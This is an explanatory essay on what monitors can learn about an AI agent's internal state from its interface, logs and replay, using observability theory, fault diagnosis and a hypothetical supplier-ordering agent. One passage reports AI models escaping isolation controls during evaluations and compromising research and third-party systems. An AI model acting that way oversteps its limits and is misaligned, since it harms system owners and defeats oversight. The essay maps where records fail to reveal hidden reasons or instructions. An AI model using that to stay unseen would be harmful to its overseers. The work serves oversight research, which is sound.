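# What an outside monitor can learn about an AI agent's internal state from its interface and logs

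## What is inside a running AI agent, and who can see which part?

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps. A large language model, a neural network that takes in and produces text, proposes each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Agents now write programs, search the web and place orders, and people who did not build them often want to know what an agent did and why. A monitor is any person, organisation or program that tries to find this out. This is hard because an agent's behaviour depends on parts that are in different places, belong to different firms, and last anywhere from a fraction of a second to years.

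The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, runs its tools and keeps its memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model on its own as stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next, so any continuity an agent has comes from the harness. The harness also changes how well the same model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of mobile programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the tasks in one harness and 12% in another. That test had only 50 tasks, but the paper also cites a rise from 2.7% to 28.3% for GPT-4 on a different coding benchmark. A monitor who knows only which model an agent runs on therefore knows rather little about the agent.

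A hypothetical furniture manufacturer lets an agent choose its suppliers. It needs 10,000 steel brackets, and three firms, Arden, Brook and Calder, have sent quotes. The manufacturer, called the deployer, runs the harness on its own servers. The harness sends requests to a model owned by another company, called the provider, through that company's API (application programming interface). The agent places the order with Brook, although Arden's quote was lower, and Arden wants to know why.

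### One step, stopped halfway

A harness works in a loop. In the version that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the harness builds the context, calls the model, and then either delivers the model's answer or runs the tool the model requested. After running a tool, it collects the result, checks whether the accumulated text has grown too long, and starts the loop again. Suppose someone could freeze the supplier agent during one of these rounds, when it has read the three quotes and the model is halfway through writing a request to look up Brook's safety certificate.

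During the step, the model's weights are in use on the provider's machines, or on those of a cloud company that hosts the model. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. They don't change during the step, and the same weights serve every other customer. Customers don't receive a copy unless the provider publishes the weights.

The model's input begins with a system prompt of standing instructions. The manufacturer wrote most of it, including instructions to prefer suppliers with current certificates and to ask a person before spending more than €50,000. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* builds this text from separate pieces, including a persona, saved memory, guidance on each tool and behavioural rules. The provider may also add a piece. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that the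 company's server writes the system message near the top of the prompt, while the customer's software supplies the tool list and the instructions. OpenAI's guide to caching also has an entry on a "hidden system message". When the provider adds hidden text, the deployer cannot reconstruct the exact prompt from its own files.

Everything the model receives in one call is its context, which software first splits into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. For the supplier agent, the context holds the system prompt, the quotes and all the earlier steps of the run. As Bolin describes it, Codex resends this whole history with every call and adds the newest items at the end, so the same text exists for a while on both sides of the API. When a long run reaches the limit on how many tokens the model can take in, the harness compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter stand-in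 that the model works from afterwards. The original is lost unless someone saved it.

Before it began the certificate request, the model wrote a few hundred words of reasoning about the quotes. The reasoning a model writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought. Providers differ in how much of it they pass on, and some send a shorter reasoning summary instead. Codex receives a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which it sends back with the next call for OpenAI's server to decrypt. Bolin writes that when customers have arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data, OpenAI still keeps the decryption key. If such a customer's harness saves the encrypted copy, the customer holds the reasoning and OpenAI holds the key, so neither can read it alone.

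Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Most are discarded once the next layer has used them. Key-value states, which OpenAI describes as intermediate states that let the model refer back to earlier tokens, last longer. A server can keep them after a call so that a later call with the same opening doesn't have to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives this cache a default lifetime of five minutes, counted from the start of the request that last used it, and offers an hour at a higher price. OpenAI's data-controls documentation sets a maximum of 24 hours. The cache holds arrays of numbers, not readable text, and stays on the provider's hardware. If the certificate register takes ten minutes to answer, the five-minute cache expires before the supplier agent makes its next call.

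A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and sampling software picks one, commonly by a random draw. When the model named a firm to look up, it might have given Brook 60% and Arden 35%. The software picked Brook, and the text that leaves the provider looks the same as if the model had given Brook 99%.

The harness also keeps memory between runs. *Phronix* (2026) describes this memory as user preferences and notes on past decisions that the harness reloads the next time. The supplier agent has a note from March that Arden delivered two weeks late. The agent wrote this note itself and may overwrite it next week. Nobody typed it into Tuesday's task.

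Earlier in the run the agent had started a sub-agent, a second instance with its own instructions, to read Brook's sixty-page contract. *RocketSmith* (2026) explains the usual arrangement: a sub-agent has its own context, system prompt and selection of tools, and the parent's conversation gains only a summary of the final response. If the sub-agent skipped a penalty clause on page 41, the parent's transcript will show no sign of it. (A transcript is the step-by-step record of one agent run, with or without its reasoning.)

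The last part is the tool results, which the harness pastes into the context. The quotes arrived through an e-mail tool, and the certificate will come from a trade association's register. The association may keep its own log of the query, under its own rules. If it corrects the register on Friday, the same query will then return a different result.

| Part | Who holds it | Does it cross a boundary? | Does anyone usually store it? | When does it disappear? |
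|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider or cloud host | No, unless the provider publishes them | Yes, as files | When the provider deletes that version; customers lose access at retirement |
| System prompt | Deployer for its own part, provider for any addition | The deployer's part goes to the provider; an addition stays there | Yes, though old versions may be missing | When someone edits it and keeps no copy |
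| Context tokens | Harness, and the provider during the call | Yes, at every call | Often, in the harness's transcript | At compaction, or when a retention period ends |
| Chain of thought | Provider | In full, as a summary, in encrypted form or not at all | Depends on the provider and the contract | After the call, or when a retention period ends |
| Activations | Provider's chips | No | No | Almost at once |
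| Key-value cache | Provider's servers | No | Only for reuse | After minutes or hours |
| Sampling choices | Provider | The chosen tokens do; the probabilities only if the interface offers them | The chosen tokens only, as a rule | Once the software has picked the token |
| Harness memory | Deployer | Any part that the harness loads into the context does | Yes, in files or a database | When the agent or a person overwrites it |
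| Sub-agent's context | Harness, and the provider during its calls | Its calls do; the parent receives a summary | Depends on the harness | At the end of the subtask, unless the harness saves it |
| Tool results | The tool's owner, then the harness | Yes, into the harness and on to the provider | Often, in the transcript | When the transcript goes; the source itself may change sooner |

The table assumes a closed model accessed through an API. A manufacturer that ran a model with published weights on its own servers would have access to everything listed except the tool owner's side of the last row.

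### Three boundaries

A deployment boundary is the line between the systems an operator controls and those that a monitor can reach. The supplier agent has two.

The provider's API is one boundary. The model's weights, activations and full chain of thought are behind it, and the manufacturer knows only what the provider sends back about them. More than one firm may operate behind the API. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when a customer uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, Amazon processes the customer's data, and any data the service retains stays in Amazon's environment.

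The other boundary is the deployer's harness. Memory, sub-agents, permission rules and tool results are inside it, while Arden, any regulator and the manufacturer's customers are outside. The boundary's position can depend on which product the deployer buys. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions and stores the transcripts until the customer deletes them. In the self-hosted version, the customer stores them.

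A third kind of boundary appears when a company runs agents for its own work, on its own model and in its own harness. The other two boundaries are then both inside the company. Staff may be able to reach every part in the table, while outsiders have no interface at all. Gertler and colleagues recount such a case. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls and compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The owners of the third-party systems could examine what had reached their own machines, but for the rest they depended on what OpenAI, or someone it gave access, chose to tell them. Experience with the public product would also have been a poor guide. OpenAI reports that in a test it built after the incident, the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more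 than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt. That figure is preliminary and comes from a single evaluation by the developer itself, but it concerns the parts that outsiders could not see.

A monitor can be inside one boundary and outside another. The manufacturer's internal auditor can open the memory store and find the March note about Arden, but sees only the version of the chain of thought that the provider sends. The provider's abuse-monitoring staff may be able to read the prompts and the model's replies, but they know the harness only through the text it sent. They cannot check whether the register really returned the certificate that appears in the context, and they never see a memory note that the harness did not load. Arden sees only the e-mail saying that its bid was unsuccessful.

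### What the interface shows and what the logging policy keeps

The information available to any of these monitors depends on the interface and the logging policy. The interface is what a system shows across the boundary while it runs. The logging policy determines what someone records, in what detail, for how long and for whom. These are separate choices, though people tend to call both "transparency". For example, a reasoning summary may appear on the manufacturer's screen without ever being saved to its disk. In Codex, by contrast, the customer can store the encrypted reasoning for as long as it likes but can't read it.

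Several parties usually set the logging policy. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and it lets approved customers opt out. Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default but may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. For certain powerful models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them. The manufacturer adds its own rules for the harness. If Arden complains six weeks after the order, the provider's 30-day copy will normally be gone, so the answer depends on what the manufacturer saved.

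A harness can keep structured logs of every model call, tool call, memory read and write, and decision branch, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. Even these logs may omit the settings under which the agent ran. Gertler and colleagues want each run to leave a copy of its starting configuration, a list of material changes and who or what requested them, and a description of its final state. In an example they compiled from public documentation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code produces none of these by itself, although its session logs and permission events let someone reconstruct part of the list of changes. Suppose the manufacturer had raised the agent's spending limit on Monday and lowered it on Wednesday. A complete list of Tuesday's tool calls would show that the agent placed an order without requesting approval, but not that the higher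 limit allowed it.

The record is everything the monitor has, including logs, the agent's outputs and the system's answers to the monitor's questions. Coverage is the share of an agent population's activity that someone records or monitors. If the manufacturer runs forty equally busy agents and logs ten, its coverage is a quarter, however good the ten logs are. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use a given record to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent was following a hidden preference for Brook. A fact is unrecoverable from a record when no analysis of that record can separate the alternatives. If Arden's only evidence is the e-mail, and the manufacturer would have sent the same e-mail whether the March note or the missing certificate decided the matter, then Arden cannot recover the reason, though the internal auditor may still be able to.

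### Kinds of access

Auditors have terms for different levels of access to a system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the software sampled each token. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the system itself, including documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Casper and colleagues also include technical assistance in this category, so a conversation with the engineers who built the system would count. People disagree about how much of this access auditors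 should get.

These definitions suit a single model better than an agent, because an agent has at least two parts with their own internals, the model and the harness. The manufacturer's auditor can read every line of the harness and still have only black-box access to the model. A monitor who can only send the agent test quotes has black-box access to both. Casper and colleagues point out that, with only black-box access, the components of an AI system can't be examined separately. If the agent refuses a test order, the refusal may come from the model, from a permission rule in the harness or from a filter at the provider.

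The definitions also don't specify when the monitor has access. With black-box access in November, a monitor can test how the agent treats a late supplier at that point, after the manufacturer has changed the prompt and the agent has rewritten its notes. White-box access in November gives the monitor the weights, but the activations from that Tuesday are gone. The monitor could try to recompute them by replay, which means running the stored inputs through the same model again. This requires the exact inputs and model version, and whether anyone still has them depends on the logging policy in place weeks earlier.

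## When can a hidden state be worked out from a record, and when can it not?

An auditor who arrives in November has only the record that someone chose to save. To find out whether that record is enough to explain the order with Brook, the auditor can take two internal states the agent might have been in and compare how probable the record is under each. If the probabilities are equal, no analysis of the record can tell the two states apart.

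Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(record | state A) ÷ P(record | state B)

Suppose the auditor thinks the March note about Arden's late delivery is twice as likely to have decided the order as a missing safety certificate. If both would have produced this exact log with the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Reading the whole log multiplies the auditor's odds by that ratio, so they stay at two to one, however clever the method.

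The auditor needs to apply this test only to the log on file, while the designer of a logging policy has to apply it to every log the policy could produce. A longer log helps only if the two states would eventually produce different logs.

### Two variables, one of them in the log

A system with two numbers in it is enough to show the test at work. Suppose the harness keeps a score for Brook, x₁, which it writes to the log, and an adjustment, x₂, which it doesn't. At each step it computes new values from the old ones by a fixed rule:

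x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the pair (x₁, x₂), the matrix A holds the rule, and y is the log entry. With C = [1 0], the log contains only the score.

If A is the identity matrix, nothing changes from step to step, so the log is 5, 5, 5 whether the adjustment is 0, 3 or −40. If A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the harness adds the adjustment to the score at every step. With a log of 5, 8, 11, the first two entries are enough to work out that the adjustment is 3.

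Engineers call a system observable if its outputs determine its starting state. Rudolf Kálmán, who introduced the idea, found a general condition for linear systems like this one. It uses a matrix made by stacking the rows C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of variables. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) states that the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent. With two variables, the rows are C and CA. For the identity matrix, CA is [1 0], the same as C, so the rank is 1. For the other matrix, CA is [1 1], which is not a multiple of [1 0], so the rank is 2.

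The log contains the same variable in both cases. A monitor can detect the adjustment in the second case because it affects something the harness logs.

The rank shows only whether the hidden state can be worked out. If the harness added a thousandth of the adjustment at each step, the rank would still be 2, but an adjustment of 3 would move the score by only 0.003 per step. A log that rounds to whole numbers would first show a change after 167 steps. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes a graded measure for Mamba, a type of language model that carries a hidden state of numbers from token to token. The measure is a matrix called the observability Gramian, and its small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that are hard to make out from the output.

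### A language model as a dynamical system

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about ordinary language models. By "feelings" they mean internal trajectories that an outsider can't tell apart by looking at the output, and they don't claim that models are sentient. They treat the context window, the last c tokens of text, as the system's state. The network turns the window into a vector of scores, and a second function turns the scores into one token. The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one at the end, and the process repeats.

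Their first theorem is that an observer of the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window once t reaches c. The proof is that these tokens are the ones the model has just generated. Suppose the window has room for four tokens and the model generates "Brook", "has", "a", "certificate". Those four tokens fill the window, and the observer has read them all.

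This property is called reconstructibility, and it concerns the current state. The theorem doesn't establish observability, which concerns the starting state. If two different opening prompts both led to "Brook has a certificate", the observer could not tell which one the model had received. A corollary covers the starting state if the output includes the full context, but it guarantees only that the observer can recover the text's "meaning", which Liu and colleagues define as the class of texts that the model would continue in the same way.

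This result is mathematically minor, and Liu and colleagues call their tools elementary. But it establishes that a stateless model's state is in the text, which the model uses as a scratch pad. The text and the weights determine the activations, so replay is possible in principle.

The result doesn't hold when there is a hidden system prompt, because the harness puts the prompt back at the front of the context for every call, so it never slides out of the window, however much the model writes. Liu and colleagues represent the prompt as an extra slot that influences every token and never appears in the output. Two system prompts that lead to the same reply then fail the test at the start of this section.

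They also measured how often this happens, using GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two older models with published weights. They tried 100 system prompts of one token each, gave the model ordinary sentences as user input, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical output made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA. When the hidden prompt was a blend of token vectors that corresponded to no word, the figures were 70% and 15%. With a simple hidden memory that carried information from the previous step, they were about 80% and 30%.

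Those percentages are weak evidence about a commercial agent. One token influences a reply weakly, while a real system prompt of several hundred words influences it strongly, though there are also vastly more prompts of that length to tell apart. In the experiments, the model also always chose its top-scoring token, and the researchers counted the groups for one user input at a time. A monitor that can send several inputs may rule out more candidates, because prompts that produce the same output for one input can produce different outputs for another. The choice of input mattered a great deal in the experiments. When Liu and colleagues optimised the input to tell 1,000 candidate system prompts apart on GPT-2, the largest group shrank to 1%, or about ten prompts that the output could not separate.

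### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the observer to see every token the model generates. The furniture manufacturer doesn't see them all if its provider sends a summary of the reasoning instead of the full chain of thought. The few hundred words of reasoning about the quotes were in the context window when the model wrote its request to the certificate register, and they influenced that request just as a hidden prompt would.

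An agent's window also contains text that the model did not write, such as the quotes, the register's answer and the March note, and the harness may replace parts of the window when it compacts the history. The equations leave out both, since they let the window change only by taking in the model's own tokens. The internal auditor can fill these gaps if the harness saved every context it sent, but Arden can't.

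The observer also has to know the model. The theorem yields tokens, and the observer needs the right weights to compute activations from them or to predict what the model would have written next. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) points out that the name a customer requests may not correspond to a stable underlying model, so the logging tool it describes stores both the requested name and the one the provider reports. The observer still has to trust the provider's report. *AgentTrace* (2026) treats the model's identity as the hidden variable. An auditor sends the agent test inputs, collects the arguments it passes to its tools and the errors that come back, and infers which of a list of known models is behind it. The paper defines the task as choosing a name from the list, so a model that isn't on the list would be misidentified as one that is.

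Liu and colleagues also assume that the model is deterministic, whereas commercial systems commonly pick tokens at random. This difference matters less than one might expect, because the observer can read each token in the window once the software has picked it. The observer still can't see the probabilities behind the pick.

### How good can a guess be?

Most records separate some states and leave others together, so it helps to have a number for how much a record is worth. One such number is the probability that the best possible guess is right. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives the formulas. Before any record, it is the probability of the likeliest state. Afterwards, it is the probability of the likeliest state given each possible record, averaged over how often each record occurs:

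V(X) = maxₓ P(x) and V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) maxₓ P(x|y), summing over all records y

Suppose Calder has dropped out and one of eight equally likely reasons determines whether the agent picks Arden or Brook. The manufacturer also receives a one-word summary of the reason.

| Reason | Supplier picked | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Brook delivers sooner | Brook | Delivery |
| A stored note mentions a late delivery by Arden | Brook | Delivery |
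| Only Brook has a current certificate | Brook | Rules |
| A hidden instruction favours Brook | Brook | Rules |
| Arden's price is lower | Arden | Cost |
| Arden doesn't charge for shipping | Arden | Cost |
| Arden uses better steel | Arden | Quality |
| Arden gives a longer guarantee | Arden | Quality |

With no record, the best guess at the reason is right one time in eight (12.5%). Knowing only the choice of supplier leaves four candidates, so the best guess is right 25% of the time. The summary leaves two, which gives 50%. No other way of sorting the reasons into four categories would do better, because when the reasons are equally likely, each possible record adds at most one eighth to the chance of guessing correctly, however many reasons its category holds. A summary that sometimes gave the wrong category would do worse.

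The data processing inequality extends this limit to anything computed from the summary. If a program turns the summary into a risk score, a chart or a long explanation without using other information about the reason, the result can't raise the 50%. Anyone who holds the summary could run the same program, so a guess based on the program's output is also a guess based on the summary. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) states the inequality for a general class of measures that includes this one.

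The limit doesn't apply when someone combines the summary with a second source. In the table above, adding the choice to the summary doesn't help, because each category already implies a supplier. But suppose each of the four categories contained one reason for Brook and one for Arden. A monitor with only the summary would still guess the reason correctly 50% of the time, but one with both the summary and the choice could identify it every time. A record that is of little use by itself may therefore be valuable to a monitor who has the right second source.

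In practice, some reasons are usually more likely than others, so background knowledge can support a good guess even when the record doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the manufacturer has investigated forty past orders with a "Delivery" summary and found that a stored note decided thirty-six of them. Guessing "a stored note" for the next one will be right about 90% of the time. That guess is a reasonable basis for deciding where to look first, but it is much weaker as evidence in Arden's complaint, because the auditor could have made it without opening this order's log, and it will be wrong in exactly those cases that differ from the usual pattern.

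### Unrecoverable from which record?

A fact that can't be worked out from one record may be obvious from another. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of how agents recover from failures. Some of these tests try several recovery actions from the same failed state and record only which did best. Suppose two actions use the same resources and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. In a single round, the first wins alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, the second wins alone with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, and otherwise they tie. If the success rates are instead 20% and 10%, the probabilities are the same, at 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so a record of winners can't distinguish the two cases.

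Xu and colleagues prove that the two cases match at every sample size. Their proof swaps every success of one action for a failure of the other, which leaves the difference between the two totals unchanged. A monitor therefore could not learn whether the actions usually work from even a million rounds of winners. It could learn this from a log of outcomes, which whoever computed the winners already had. The confusion also arises in practice. For one model in their experiments, two independent sets of runs agreed on the best actions 85.4% of the time, while the chosen actions succeeded 1.4% of the time. The agreement came entirely from cases where everything had failed and all the actions tied at zero.

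Other facts can be recovered from the record at hand, but only with a lot of data. With outcomes logged, Xu and colleagues could certify the better action 97.9% of the time from 128 runs per action when the success rates differed by 0.40. When the difference was 0.06, they could certify it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. The alternatives can be distinguished from the record here, so more runs would eventually show which action is better, though a monitor may not have the resources for them. The adjustment that shows up after 167 steps is another such case.

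A fact can be recoverable even if a monitor lacks the resources to check it. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that no monitor who sees only a model's text can reliably tell grounded answers from plausible inventions. Their example is the question of what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model gives its conclusion, and if it doesn't, an honest model declines to answer. A model whose only input is the question has the same probability of each reply whether or not the study exists. It therefore can't give the right answer more than half the time when the study exists and decline more than half the time when it doesn't, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. A second theorem covers models that can look things up. It assumes that the monitor lacks the resources to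 check an invented answer and so observes the same thing whether or not the study exists.

Mason and Anand's argument is sound within those assumptions, but their measurements suggest that the text of good and invented answers often does differ. They report AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a good answer above an invented one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Response length alone reached 0.63, and combinations of text features reached up to 0.70. The models' own statements of confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which Mason and Anand present as a failure of self-report. It is one, but a monitor who reversed the ranking would have scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on the same questions. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, reached 0.757. It beat the text measures by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points when the monitor could check between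 10% and 30% of answers. An interface that exports token probabilities therefore gives a modestly better record, though text alone also helps a monitor identify invented answers.

### When one property is enough

A monitor seldom needs to know the whole state. In the table of eight reasons, the summary identifies the exact reason only half the time, but it always settles whether the reason had to do with delivery. A record settles a yes-or-no question if the answer is the same for every state the record leaves open. The "Rules" category doesn't settle the question "Did a hidden instruction decide it?" because it contains both the hidden instruction and the certificate.

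Engineers have studied this problem for faults in discrete-event systems, such as lifts and assembly lines, which change through separate events. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) credits Sampath and colleagues with the first study, in 1995. The observer can't see the faults and has to infer them from other events. A system is diagnosable if the observer can always infer a fault after some delay. According to *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022), this means that once the delay has passed, every run that gives the same observations must also contain the fault.

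The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate the condition with four small systems. In each, a normal run goes on forever and produces the entry p at every step, and a hidden error may occur at any time.

| System | What the observer sees if the error occurs | Can the observer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | p up to one step after the error, then r forever | Yes, two steps after the error |
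| S2 | p forever | No |
| S3 | A blank at the moment of the error, then p forever | Yes, at once |
| S4 | p for any length of time, then r forever | Yes, but the wait has no upper limit |

Suppose compaction silently removes the supplier agent's instruction to ask a person before spending more than €50,000. If the agent always places a large order two steps later without asking, the case is S1. If it only ever buys small items, the case is S2, and its log looks the same as a healthy agent's. S3 corresponds to a harness that numbers its log entries and skips a number when it compacts. In S4 a large order is certain to come, but it may come tomorrow or in three years. Bollig counts S4 as diagnosable, but it is not diagnosable under the definition in *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023), which requires the observer to identify the fault within a bounded number of events.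 The stricter definition makes more sense for a manufacturer whose money is at stake. That paper also uses a separate term, isolatability, for being able to say which type of fault occurred.

The opposite of diagnosability is opacity, where the observer can never be certain that a secret event has happened. Bollig notes that opacity still allows the observer to be certain that the event has not happened. A monitor may therefore be able to rule out from a record that an agent followed a hidden instruction, even if it could never confirm that the agent did. Bollig's monitors therefore return "true" if a property holds in every run compatible with the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and a question mark otherwise.

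All of this requires a model of what the system can do, which Bollig assumes is available. Nobody has a complete list of a language-model agent's possible runs. Two possible runs with the same log, one faulty and one healthy, are enough to show that the log can't establish the fault with certainty. But a guarantee that the log will always reveal the fault has to cover every possible run, which for an agent means relying on a simplified model.

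### Reading the log or asking questions

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) computes 31 simple measures from an agent's log, such as how often the agent repeats an action or runs into an error. It also goes beyond reading the log by querying the agent repeatedly at the same point in its task to see how consistent its intended actions are. Repeated queries can reveal how strongly an agent prefers an action, which a single log can't. If the manufacturer restored the supplier agent's context and ran the same step a hundred times, about sixty requests to look up Brook would suggest a preference near 60%, and a hundred requests would rule out that figure.

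*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves how large the difference between reading and intervening can be. The hidden variable is a human user's bias, not a model's internal state. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of those results. An observer who sees the choices but not the results must decide whether the user is biased.

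In one configuration, the biased user perceives 75% of successes as successes and mistakes 15% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time therefore seems to work 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. An unbiased user whose option works 45% of the time perceives successes at the same rate. The proof proceeds round by round. Both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, so their first choices have the same probabilities. What they perceive next also has the same probabilities, so their updated beliefs do too, and the same holds for every later round. Each sequence of choices therefore has the same probability for both users, and an observer who starts at 50% on whether the user is biased stays at 50% however many choices they see.

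The test results match the proof. Standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time on records of up to 800 choices. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8% and 50.7% on records of up to 400. An observer who could also see the results did learn which user was which, so the bias could be recovered from a record that included them.

For the interventions, Biechy and colleagues switch to confirmation bias, where a user dismisses failures more readily the more confident they already are in an option. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row, which leads an unbiased user to give up on it while a confident biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely when the observer also dictated the choices, and 27 were enough when it only made an option fail after the user had chosen it. Qwen3-4B improved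 too, but unevenly. Its confidence scores ranked biased users above unbiased ones with an AUC of up to 0.92, but its yes-or-no verdicts were never more than 68% accurate because it was poor at choosing the cutoff between the two types.

A query helps a monitor only if the two hidden states would respond to it differently. The proof that intervening works covers the confirmation bias, while the proof that reading fails covers the fixed misperception, so these results don't show that intervening works wherever reading fails. Whether an observer could detect the confirmation bias by reading alone is an open question. For a fixed misperception in which the user never mistakes a failure for a success, Biechy and colleagues prove that forced failures reveal nothing, since both types of user perceive them correctly. The two-variable system has the same weakness when A is the identity matrix. An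 auditor could add 2 to the score as often as they liked, and the log would go from 5 to 7 whatever the hidden adjustment was.

Interventions on people are also disruptive. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures would be far too much for real users, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. A software agent is easier to test, because the manufacturer can run a copy with invented quotes without placing orders. As with replay, though, the manufacturer can use the copy to explain Tuesday's order only if the copy starts from the state saved that day.

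## Can internal states be recomputed later from what was stored?

The activations behind Tuesday's order disappeared almost as soon as the provider's chips had used them. Someone with the model's weights and the full sequence of tokens can still recompute them in November, because in a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, the activations depend only on those two things. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes the vector at any position as a function of the token there and the tokens before it. The key-value cache also carries numbers from step to step, but the model could compute them again from the earlier tokens.

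Suppose the manufacturer's auditor wants to know what the model was computing when it decided to look up Brook. The weights are behind the API, so an engineer at the provider would have to do the replay:

1. Load the version of the weights that served Tuesday's call.
2. Rebuild the token sequence as the model received it, from the system prompt to the last token of the request, including the reasoning.
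3. Feed in the whole sequence, with software that copies out the vectors at the layers and positions of interest.
4. Look at the probability the model now gives to each token it wrote on Tuesday. If many of them come out as wildly improbable, the weights are probably the wrong ones or part of the sequence is missing.

The engineer doesn't have to reproduce Tuesday's random draws, because each draw affected later activations only through the token it picked, and the log has that token. During replay, the engineer feeds the model the logged tokens instead of sampling new ones. If the model generated the passage again, it might pick Arden where it had picked Brook, and the activations after that would no longer be those of Tuesday's run.

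Replay also recovers probabilities that the log didn't record, those the model gave to the tokens the software didn't pick. The engineer could see whether Brook had a probability of 60% or 99%. For this the engineer does need the sampling settings, because one of them, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token.

### Why nobody needs to store the activations

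A rough calculation shows how much space replay saves. Take a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, meaning that each layer passes on a vector of 10,000 numbers for every token. For a run of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes a number and four bytes a token:

activations: 100,000 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 200 GB

tokens: 100,000 × 4 bytes = 400 KB

The activations take up 500,000 times as much space as the tokens, even counting only one of the vectors the network computes for each token at each layer. If each of the manufacturer's forty agents made one such run a day, the activations would fill 8 TB a day and the tokens 16 MB.

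The weights also take up space. A standard transformer of this size has about 120 billion of them, or 240 GB at two bytes each, but one copy is enough to replay every run on that model. Replay also lets the auditor decide afterwards which activations to examine. Those from one layer at 1,000 positions take up 20 MB.

### What has to survive

For an exact replay, somebody must still have all of the following:

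- The weights, at the numerical precision the provider used, and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task or customer. Once the provider deletes a retired version, nobody can replay the runs made on it.
- The token numbers, or the text together with the software that split it into tokens.
- The whole system prompt, including anything the provider added.
- The full chain of thought. A reasoning summary is no substitute, since the model would compute different activations for the summary's words.
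- Images and tool results as they reached the model. A link to Arden's brochure won't do if Arden has changed the brochure or the harness shrank the pictures.
- The context of each separate call, if the harness compacted the history between calls.
- A description of any intervention on the activations. Engineers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations in mid-computation, and this leaves no token in the log. The description has to give the vector, its strength, and the layers and positions where the engineers added it.

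A gap in the stored text affects only the vectors that come after it, because each vector depends only on tokens at or before its own position. If the certificate register's answer is missing, the engineer can still recover everything the model computed before the answer arrived, but if the system prompt is missing, no later vector is reliable.

The manufacturer holds some of these items and the provider holds others, so a replay usually needs files from both. An outside investigator who can't query the model can't replay anything, even with the complete transcript.

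### Numerical differences between runs

Even when everything has survived, the recomputed numbers will usually differ slightly from the originals. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the varying order to changes in how many customers' requests a server processes together in a batch. It rejects the common explanation that a chip's parallel cores finish their work at unpredictable times, because the operations in a forward pass (one run of data through the network) return exactly the same bits when the server's inputs are exactly the same. The server divides up the sums differently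 depending on the size of the batch, so the supplier agent's activations on Tuesday depended very slightly on how busy the server was.

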